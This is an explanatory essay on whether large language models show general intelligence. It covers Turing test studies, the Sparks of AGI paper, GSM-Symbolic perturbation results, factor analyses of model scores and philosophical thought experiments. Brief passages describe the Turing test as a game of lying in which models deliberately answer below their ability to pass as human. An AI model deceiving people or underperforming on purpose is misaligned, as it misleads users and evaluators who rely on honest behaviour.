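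However, the low scores without the persona may understate what the models could do, much as a fluent foreign speaker can fail to pass for a local. Jones and Bergen defend the persona by arguing that every program needs some instructions, and that a model with none would say it was an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. Jones and Bergen add that although superficial habits can make a model lose, it cannot win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with.

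ELIZA's results partly support that last argument. ELIZA had no grasp of the conversation, but judges took it for the human 23% of the time because they had mistaken ideas about AI. That was not enough to pass. To pass, a program had to reply sensibly and in character to whatever strangers typed, a broad ability that no program had when Weizenbaum was writing. But this ability is close to fluent conversation, which became much weaker evidence of general intelligence once developers could produce it by training programs on text. Winning against a person in a few minutes of small talk does not add much to that evidence.

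It is also unclear how much credit the models deserve, because researchers found the persona by trying out different instructions. The short instructions gave the models a goal and plenty of background but no method for reaching the goal, and the models mostly failed to find one. In Bergen's view, the models were able to appear human but perhaps less able to work out what that would take. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and by that definition finding a method is a large part of the task. The later experiment does not show whether newer models are better at this, because all its language models received the persona.

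### Dennett's defence of the test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended Turing's test in a 1985 essay, *Can Machines Think?*, on the condition that judges may ask whatever they like. He called this unrestricted test "the only test that is of any theoretical interest at all". He argued that nothing could pass it without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. Answering a few well-chosen questions can require an enormous amount of knowledge, and the machine cannot predict which questions will come. A judge might ask why road crews use salt, then why it stops working in extreme cold, and then what the crews should do at a ski resort beside a trout stream.

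Jones and Bergen add a more recent reason to value the test. Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions on a narrow subject, and a model may have been trained on those questions or very similar ones. In a Turing test, the judge can make up new questions on the spot and follow up on answers that look weak. When a proposed replacement test included asking models about their reasoning, Huma Shah, a computing professor who has run Turing tests, told Communications of the ACM that Turing's test already allows such questions.

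Dennett's argument depends on judges using this freedom, but most of the 2025 judges made friendly conversation, like the credulous judges Rapaport describes. The 73% result is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4.5 would have done in the test Dennett was defending.

Harder questions would also work differently from how Dennett expected in 1985. He assumed that a judge would identify a machine by its failure to answer them. A judge is more likely to identify a current model by its ability, because it answers too well. To pass, a program has to give less knowledgeable answers than it could.

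### Deception and the Eugene Goostman result

Some critics see this as a reason to give up the test. The AI researcher François Chollet told Communications of the ACM that a good test has an exact goal and measures how close a system comes to it, whereas a Turing test is about deceiving people. Jones partly agrees, and described the test to UC San Diego as "a game about lying for the models". Skill at lying in conversation is worth measuring for its own sake, but a very intelligent system could be bad at lying or refuse to do it.

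The test also depends heavily on what judges are willing to excuse. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first to pass, after it convinced 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations. Kastrenakes reports in *Google futurist Ray Kurzweil and other experts say chatbot didn't pass* that the program pretended to be a 13-year-old writing in a second language. This gave judges an explanation for poor grammar, gaps in knowledge and odd changes of subject, so they expected less of it than of an adult native speaker.

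The organisers derived their 30% pass mark from the 70% in Turing's prediction, which he offered as a forecast, not as a threshold for thinking. Goostman failed to fool two thirds of the judges. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4.5 without its persona won 36% of its games, which Jones and Bergen do not treat as a reliable pass.

### Longer conversations and more demanding judges

Five minutes of chat with two strangers at once leaves little time for probing. In their later experiment, Jones and Bergen gave 205 new Prolific participants 15 minutes per game and did not let them finish early. The median conversation grew from eight messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead.

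GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games, with a 95% interval of 51–67%. LLaMa won 56% of 151 games (48–63%), almost the same as in the first experiment, and ELIZA won 17% of 95 games (11–26%). Judges were not more accurate in games with more messages, so the shortness of the first experiment does not explain its result, at least for ordinary judges.

Judges have identified the machine more reliably in other tests. Rahimov and colleagues describe one with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, and another with sessions of about seven minutes, in which they identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. Rahimov and colleagues attribute the first result to the extra time. But both models were older than GPT-4.5, and the 15-minute experiment gives some reason to think that the model and its instructions mattered more than the extra time.

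Rahimov and colleagues also ran their own experiment, varying the conditions but not the model. In the simple version, people chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always an AI. In the demanding version, the judge had five minutes with a person and a program side by side. The person helped the judge, and the two of them earned a bonus if the judge was right. A short quiz removed people who had not read the instructions. Correct verdicts rose from 44% in the simple version to 71% in the demanding one when the program was instructed to act human, and from 68% to 93% when it was not.

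Each of the four conditions had only 29 to 41 judges, and the model was Llama 3.2 1B, tiny by 2025 standards. Too many things changed at once to tell which of them helped, but the experiment does show that a model's pass rate depends on the test conditions. Jones and Bergen paid no bonus for correct verdicts, and they accept that judges might do better with higher stakes or practice with feedback.

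More conversation also helps only if the judge can use it. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to distinguish human group discussions from ones that language models had generated. Discussion length had no significant overall effect on their accuracy, and they did little better than chance on threads of 16 posts.

Expert judges might do better, but the evidence is thin. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, lay participants' self-rated knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use did not predict their accuracy, although frequent users may be better at recognising longer AI-written texts. An expert would know the jailbreaks and strange inputs that worked best in 2025, and would probably identify more programs with them. But recognising a language model this way would not show that it lacked general intelligence, since an intelligent machine could have the same telltale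 habits.

The best-known plan for a longer test is a bet. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, and the winner chooses a charity to receive it. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer must meet two conditions:

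- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The Daily Dot pointed out that Goostman's conversations had lasted only five minutes, whereas the bet requires eight hours from each judge. Kurzweil did not claim the money, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014).

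GPT-4.5 has not met the terms of the bet either. Two hours would give a judge time to invent a card game, teach it to each candidate and play it, which was impractical in the 2025 experiment. The judge could also change the rules halfway through to see who adapted. Playing well would be better evidence of general intelligence than any amount of small talk, because the candidate could not have learned that game from training text. Kapor wrote in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a computer would have to communicate at least as competently as a person, and a judge with two hours could check this.

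The rules do not require judges to do this or to be experts. A committee chooses the judges, and Kurzweil and Kapor, or people acting for them, hold two of its three seats. Three judges are also very few. A computer with an even chance of fooling each of them would meet the first condition half the time. The rules require at least three trials per session, which helps, but they do not specify how many the computer must pass.

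Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win his bet. Barnett (2020) asked users of the prediction site Metaculus, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, whether a computer would pass under the terms of the bet, and in October 2025 they put the chance at 85%. On a separate question about a long Turing test with informed and adversarial judges, their median date for the first pass was May 2029.

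## GPT-4 and the 2023 claim of early general intelligence

In March 2023, two years before GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. A Turing test shows how well a program can pass for a person. The Microsoft researchers looked for general intelligence more directly, by giving OpenAI's GPT-4 unusual tasks from many fields. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, still incomplete AGI system.

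Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and its researchers could use GPT-4 before the public. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4, but the researchers' 2023 paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", is still the best-known attempt to infer general intelligence from a wide range of impressive answers. Most of the objections to it also apply to later attempts.

### The unicorn and the eggs

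Bubeck and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's training data included the usual benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), so they made up their own tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law, psychology and other fields. They read the answers and asked follow-up questions, much like Turing's oral examiner. They defined intelligence using a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, which describes a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, and learning quickly and from experience.

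The researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in scientific documents. A TikZ program lists shapes and their coordinates, and the drawing appears only when a computer runs the code. The version they tested handled only text, so it could not see the drawing. It had to choose shapes for the body, legs and horn, and coordinates that would make them meet. The drawings were crude but recognisable. The researchers repeated the request over about a month, while OpenAI was still training the model, and the unicorns got better.

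They then removed the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to add one, and it put the horn on the head. This is better evidence than the drawing, because GPT-4 could have memorised code for some animal, but to place the horn it had to work out which part of the code drew the head.

Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in three rows of three, and resting the laptop on the eggs, with the bottle and then the nail on top. The earlier ChatGPT had put the eggs last, balanced on the nail. GPT-4's answer takes account of the shape and strength of each object, and probably nobody had written about that pile before. However, a popular classroom demonstration involves stacking books on eggs to show how much weight eggs can bear, so part of the answer might have come from training text.

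Bubeck and colleagues also reported failures. Asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 answered 88 instead of 92, although it did much better at such sums when it wrote out the steps. They blamed the model's difficulty planning ahead, since it produces text one token at a time without going back. It struggled, for example, to write a poem whose last line reversed the words of the first. It stated invented facts with confidence, its answers could change when a prompt was slightly reworded, and it could not learn from experience after training. Learning from experience is part of the 1994 definition, so by the researchers' own account GPT-4 met only some of it. They described their approach as subjective and informal, and accepted that it might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation.

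### Whether the tests measured general intelligence

Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what the tester claims it measures. GPT-4 could have done well on these tasks for reasons other than general intelligence.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, turns a test of reasoning into a test of memory. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, around when its training data ended, but much worse on later ones. Bubeck and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by inventing tasks, but they could not search the training data to check that the tasks were new.

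In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of contamination without needing the training data. The researchers, most of them at Apple, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, and wrote 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that works out the answers should do about equally well on the original and new questions. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new ones. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed at 95%.

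This evidence is weaker than it first looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a change too large to put down to chance. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant when the researchers reworded the instructions and worked examples. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder for some models whether or not they have memorised anything. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results would not be significant under a statistical test that other researchers prefer.

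Selected examples can also mislead. *Sparks* presents many single conversations, and a reader who sees one good answer cannot tell how often the model would have given a bad one. In the test with 50 versions of each GSM8K question, Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on sets of 100 questions differed by more than 12 percentage points, and those of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini by about 15, although the sets differed only in names and numbers. Someone choosing which set to publish could make the same model look considerably better or worse.

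Researchers would normally settle such doubts by repeating the tests, but they could not use the same model. Bubeck and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-4 for *Sparks*, and OpenAI trained it further before releasing it to the public. Even when a company sells access to a model, researchers often leave it out of their checks. Długosz and colleagues omitted all four OpenAI models in the Apple study because of cost and practicality. Models that anyone can download are easier to check, but they can also disappear. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took test scores from the website Hugging Face, and three months later 264 of their 2,680 models were no longer there.

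Scores on tests written for people are also harder to interpret when a model takes the test. Mitchell points out that examiners who set an IQ test or a bar exam assume that the person taking it has not memorised thousands of books or large parts of the internet. Examiners also rely on knowing what else people with a given score can usually do. Ilić and Gignac found that the median model answered 79% of questions about high-school US history correctly but only 9% of the grade-school maths word problems in GSM8K. A pupil who did that well in history would almost certainly solve more of the maths problems. Part of the gap comes from the format, since the history questions offered four answers to choose from and the word problems offered none. Most of the models were also small. Even so, their history scores did not indicate the maths ability that the same scores would in a pupil.

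### Jagged ability and the kiwi problem

Researchers call such a profile jagged because success on tasks that people find hard does not predict success on tasks that they find easier. Mitchell asks how a system that beats people at advanced mathematics can sometimes fail at elementary-school problems, and why it may answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with it in another. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Jaggedness also makes it difficult for users to judge a model from a few answers.

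Her main example comes from the Apple study. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, because size doesn't affect the count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

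Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses like this to their new versions of the questions, and every model in the table below scored lower. OpenAI had trained the two o1 models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
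| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

These drops are far larger than the ones Długosz and colleagues disputed, and their re-analysis did not cover the irrelevant clauses. Extra length does not seem to be the cause either, since *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that padding such problems with harmless text changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

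Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models imitate solution steps from their training data and do not reason in the full sense. In school problems, nearly every number matters, and a phrase like "but five of them" usually means subtraction. A model that has learned this pattern will subtract the small kiwis. Showing some models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause did not restore their scores.

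The table does not support the stronger claim that these models could not reason at all. The kiwi answer is a selected example, because o1-mini solved about two thirds of the altered problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models with an imagined pupil who understands mathematics, but give no scores for real pupils, some of whom would surely subtract the five kiwis too. Some clauses are also less clear than the one about small fruit. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. The models left out the donated items, while the intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader might reasonably wonder why it was included.

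At least some of the models could do the necessary arithmetic. *DIMSUM* (2025) reports that several Llama models, including an older and fairly small one, solved the kiwi problem when they also received an outline of the text that marked the small kiwis as background. The outline identified the detail to ignore, which was the hardest part of the problem. In linguists' terms, the models' performance understated their competence at arithmetic, because they lacked the judgement to leave a number out.

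### How newer models do on altered problems

The Apple study dates from October 2024. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the same 100 questions in new ways and tested four models on them, including two from 2025. The new alterations matter because the kiwi problem has become famous, and a newer model may have learned the answer.

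OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98% on the original questions and 97% on versions with irrelevant but plausible sentences added. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94% and 95%. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%. The second score for each model gives more weight to the more heavily altered questions, so the comparison is approximate, but the added sentences clearly had little effect on the two newer models' scores.

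The four models did badly when a question rested on an impossible premise, such as a basket holding minus twelve kiwis. The two newer models and GPT-4o-mini correctly pointed out the problem only 7–8% of the time and otherwise mostly calculated an answer. Phi4-mini, the smallest and otherwise weakest of the four, pointed it out 47% of the time. Golsefid had told the models to return a number, which may have discouraged objections. But under the same instruction all four pointed out missing information in at least 92% of cases, so they were able to object. Another language model marked the answers, and its marking was not checked against that of humans.

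Irrelevant material can still harm strong models in longer tasks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a mixture of reasoning, search and tool-use tasks. Its average score fell from 78% to 71% when the researchers added random documents, and to 63% when they added an unrelated chat. Its score on hard science questions fell from 84% to 72% in both cases. *QMFOL* (2026) is a test that adds up to 20 useless rules to logic problems. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost some accuracy on it, but less than most of the other models.

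Mitchell was therefore right in June 2026 that puzzling failures persisted, but her example was out of date. The better models of 2025 mostly handled sentences like the one about kiwis. Their abilities were still uneven, but the gaps were elsewhere, so it is risky to argue from any one famous mistake that language models cannot reason.

### Mastery of language and the ability to reason

Bubeck and colleagues claimed that GPT-4's abilities went beyond mastery of language, and assessing that claim requires a way to tell such abilities from language mastery itself. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and four colleagues offered one in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, first released in January 2023. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, knowledge of a language's words and grammar, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language to get things done.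 Functional competence also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. o1-mini showed formal but not functional competence when it explained in faultless English why Oliver had 185 kiwis.

Part of the evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce or understand language through brain damage, often from a stroke. Some can still do sums, play chess or work out what caused an event. In a 2005 study, Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three patients who could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence such as "the man killed the lion". All three could still do subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, and calculations with brackets.

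Brain imaging also indicates that using language and reasoning are at least partly separate processes in adults. When healthy people read or listen to sentences, a group of areas, mostly in the left half of the brain, becomes active. These areas respond very little when people do arithmetic or logic puzzles, which depend largely on other regions.

The patients with aphasia could reason without much language. This makes it plausible that a chatbot could be fluent without reasoning much, which is the worry about chatbots. But the brain evidence cannot show that any chatbot is like this, because a neural network need not separate language from reasoning as the brain does.

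Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues judged the models of their time to be very good at formal competence but unreliable at functional competence. This roughly describes the typical model in Ilić and Gignac's sample, which read history passages well but failed at word problems. It is less true of recent models, which have had extra training in problem solving; o4-mini, for example, solved 98% of its grade-school questions. This progress does not contradict Mahowald and colleagues, who had expected functional competence to require specialised training or extra components.

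Their distinction is still useful for interpreting a conversation, because fluent wording shows only formal competence, and other abilities have to be tested separately. But it no longer summarizes what language models can and cannot do. A model that solves hard problems and then calculates with an impossible number of kiwis has some ability to reason but failed to apply it to the kiwi question.

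### A general factor in model scores

Psychologists have a different way of asking whether intelligence is general, based on the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. A statistical method called factor analysis summarises that correlation in a single number for each person, the general factor or *g*. In its simplest form, the method treats each score as the sum of two parts:

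z = λ × g + e

Here z is a person's score on a test relative to the average, g is the person's general level, λ is the test's loading (how strongly the test reflects that level), and e is everything else, such as special skills and luck. The average of λ² over all the tests is the share of the variation in scores that the general factor explains, usually 40–50% in people.

The same calculation can be done with models instead of people. Ilić and Gignac narrowed their collection to 591 reasonably distinct models and used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a stronger factor in a different sample, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used a closely related method on a few well-known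 models.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Language models share a general factor that looks stronger than the human one, though this is less impressive than it sounds. Models do not get tired or distracted halfway through a test, so their scores contain less random error. Ilić and Gignac's tests were also fairly similar to one another, and none measured spatial ability.

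Models also differ from a natural population because developers train them on overlapping text, aim at the same benchmarks and try to make each model better than the last at everything. Later models therefore do better than early ones on most tests. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%.

The same paper suggests that the factor is weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released in the year to March 2024 and 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend. Removing the factor means subtracting a nearly equal mixture of five scores, which forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The paper found an average of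 −0.24, but nevertheless takes the negative correlations as a sign of specialisation.

Ilić and Gignac decline to call their factor general intelligence. Intelligence tests are supposed to present new problems, but models have trained on so much text that high scores may reflect what Ilić and Gignac call achievement, meaning knowledge and practised skill. Legg and Hutter draw a similar distinction between experience and the ability to learn. A correlation between scores cannot distinguish achievement from general intelligence, because a model with more training would do better on every test in either case.

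Even a factor that did reflect intelligence would describe differences between models, without showing that any one model can do most of what a person can. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% in history and 2%, 4% and 6% in arithmetic. The correlation is perfect, but none can do arithmetic. Ilić and Gignac's data are somewhat similar. Scores in US history and on word problems correlated at 0.67, although the median model got 79% in history and 9% on word problems.

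A person who does well on a vocabulary test can probably do arithmetic, because they are probably better than average at it and the average adult can do it. The factor supports only the first of these reasons, and there is no guarantee that the average model can do what the average adult can.

A factor also cannot reflect abilities that every tested model lacks. If all the models score zero on a test, their scores do not vary and cannot correlate with anything. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. If the other models scored zero too, a factor analysis would miss this ability. Finding such gaps takes tests that compare models directly with people on unfamiliar tasks, as ARC-AGI-3 does with games.

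## The 2026 argument in Nature that language models already have general intelligence

In February 2026, four professors at UC San Diego argued in an invited comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who helped run the 2025 Turing test.) Bubeck and colleagues had made a more qualified claim, calling GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI system. Chen and colleagues argued about what existing results prove, as did most of their critics, and reported no new experiment.

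### The argument in steps

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. People recognise general intelligence in one another from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
3. A fair judge applies the same standard to machines.
4. Current LLMs do at least as well as many people whom everyone credits with general intelligence.
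5. General intelligence is the best explanation of this behaviour.
6. Current LLMs therefore have general intelligence.

The first four steps show at most that LLMs meet the standard people apply to one another. Something other than general intelligence might cause the same behaviour, so the conclusion also depends on the fifth step. Critics mostly attack that step.

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. In a passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, they refine this into breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they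 compare LLMs with people, who clearly have general intelligence, and with a pocket calculator, which clearly lacks it however well it calculates.

Erika Johnson, writing for the professors' university, reports that they sort the evidence into three tiers.

| Tier | Evidence | Do current LLMs meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
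| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and few people meet it |

They also say that general intelligence does not require a system to be free of error, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass human beings. Nor does a system have to be fast, efficient or profitable, which they regard as industry's requirements for a product.

An olympiad medal is excellent evidence of general intelligence in a teenager but weaker evidence in a model, because models have uneven abilities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI models can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still cannot reliably tell the time. Chen and colleagues can reply that they never required a system to do everything. But someone who sees the medal and assumes the model can do simple tasks will sometimes be wrong.

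One philosopher raised a different doubt about fairness in the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*. Chen and colleagues don't require a model to match the best specialists, because no single person masters every field. But no single person has a model's memory or computing power either, and someone who had them might do far better. These advantages matter when performance is used as evidence of intelligence, though not when the question is only what a model can do. An examiner would likewise expect more from a candidate who was allowed to consult books.

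### Their answers to six objections

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of text according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Johnson says that Chen and colleagues take this parrot objection to imply that LLMs must fail on truly new problems. If the objection does imply that, LLMs' success at the expert tier is evidence against it, because olympiad organisers set new problems every year.

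However, an old method can solve a new problem. One commenter at Leiter Reports argued that LLMs only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen, but can do a lot this way because most human work, including science, is interpolation too. Another replied that text varies in so many ways that virtually every new input lies outside the training examples, which makes it hard to distinguish interpolation from anything else. Checking that a solution is new also takes work. The same discussion quotes an early 2026 study of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which reports that four AI-assisted solutions announced as new duplicated published work.

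These doubts make some successes weaker evidence, but the prediction that a parrot must fail still does not hold. The claim about meaning is harder to test, because a system might solve new problems and still attach no meaning to its words.

Critics also say that LLMs have no world model, an internal representation of how things behave. Chen and colleagues answer that to have one, an LLM needs only to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. By this standard, an LLM has some model of bottles if it says that a bottle will break when dropped on concrete but not on a mattress. Ali Hasan objected at Daily Nous that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which Chen and colleagues do not address. They define a world model by its output, so a long enough list of stored answers would count as one.

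There is also evidence that the ability is patchy. The IntPhys 2 benchmark tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, reported that the best models did only slightly better than chance. Those models could still answer many questions about falling objects when the questions were put in words.

Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence needs a body. They argue that people would credit intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story found this inconsistent, because Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do but call it bias when critics include tasks that involve movement. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a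 body and acted on the world throughout his life. He argued that supporters of embodiment care about bodies because general intelligence requires getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. This is a better objection than one about limbs, but software can get feedback too. An LLM that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects the program is adapting to its surroundings in a limited way.

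The comment concedes that LLMs do not form independent goals, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when people asked. A commenter at Leiter Reports replied that nobody specifies the task in an open-ended situation, so a general intelligence would have to work out what was worth doing. If the user does this, the commenter argued, the generality belongs to the user. Another commenter answered that companies keep models from developing their own goals because unpredictable goals would be dangerous, and that researchers have built experimental agents that set goals for themselves. People would probably call an employee intelligent if she did everything asked of her superbly but never started anything herself. She would not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, though, which requires a highly autonomous system.

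Chen and colleagues play down hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, because people also have false memories and biases and state them confidently. They add that newer models hallucinate less. A commenter at Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends and tends to make mistakes there, whereas an LLM's mistakes are unpredictable. This difference matters more than the number of errors, but its size varies between models. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of questions on SimpleQA, a test with highly specific questions and no internet access. Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated much less often. Doing well on the test requires a model to recognise when it is uncertain, so some models evidently have part of the ability that the commenter said LLMs lack.

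The last objection is that a child learns a concept from a few examples, while an LLM needs vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but if both players now took up Go, most people would expect the faster learner to do better, and general intelligence is supposed to help with unfamiliar games. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, which would make the faster learner more intelligent. LLMs can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt, which narrows the gap with the child, but the model does not change and a new conversation starts without the examples.

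### Block's table, Searle's room and the octopus

Philosophers have imagined systems that give good answers without understanding them. Some of these cases show that behaviour cannot define intelligence, but behaviour could still be evidence of it.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the judge types again, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far. The machine would pass any one-hour Turing test by looking up its replies, and Block concluded that the only intelligence involved was the programmers'.

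Nobody could build this machine. If a judge had only 1,000 possible things to type at each turn, a conversation of 27 turns would require 10⁸¹ paths through the table, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument does not depend on building it, because a definition has to give the right answer in imaginary cases too. If the table isn't intelligent, intelligence cannot simply be the ability to produce sensible replies. Tim Maudlin uses the example this way against the informal definition that Chen and colleagues start with.

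The lookup table does little to weaken behaviour as evidence. A judge who has had a long, sensible conversation can be certain that no complete table produced it, because such a table would be larger than the visible universe. An LLM also has far too few weights to hold one, so it has to work out most of its replies somehow. Maudlin thinks LLMs have shown that an unintelligent system can usually answer well without being that large, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. Small tables are a problem, however. A model that has memorised the questions in a benchmark is using one, which is why contamination can ruin a test.

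In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argued that a computer could not understand anything merely by running a program. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English, while people outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he does not understand. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back, based only on the shapes of the symbols he receives. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

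One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and still would not understand a word. Defenders say his failure to notice any understanding doesn't prove that the larger process has none. Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it can connect words with things. Searle said the cameras would only supply more symbols. Neither side has an experiment that would settle the matter, and intuitions about a man carrying out billions of steps by hand are weak evidence.

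If Searle is right, running a program doesn't produce understanding, however good the answers are, so good answers neither define understanding nor provide evidence that a program has it. But the room can still solve problems. If general intelligence is the ability to solve problems, a room with a good enough rulebook would have it without understanding. Searle's argument therefore counts against Chen and colleagues' conclusion only if general intelligence includes understanding in his sense.

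The third case comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistical patterns. After a long time, it cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It can manage the usual chat, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that a system cannot learn meaning, the connection between words and what speakers use them for, from the form of language alone.

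Unlike Searle's room, the octopus eventually gives itself away, so the story does not count against defining intelligence by perfect behaviour. It even supports using behaviour as evidence, provided that the judge asks about something sufficiently new. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. Their training data includes far more than two people's chat, with plenty of text about wild animals and weapons, and many models now process images too. The example now looks like a poor prediction of what text-trained systems would be unable to do. Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, like Searle's, does not depend on such failures.

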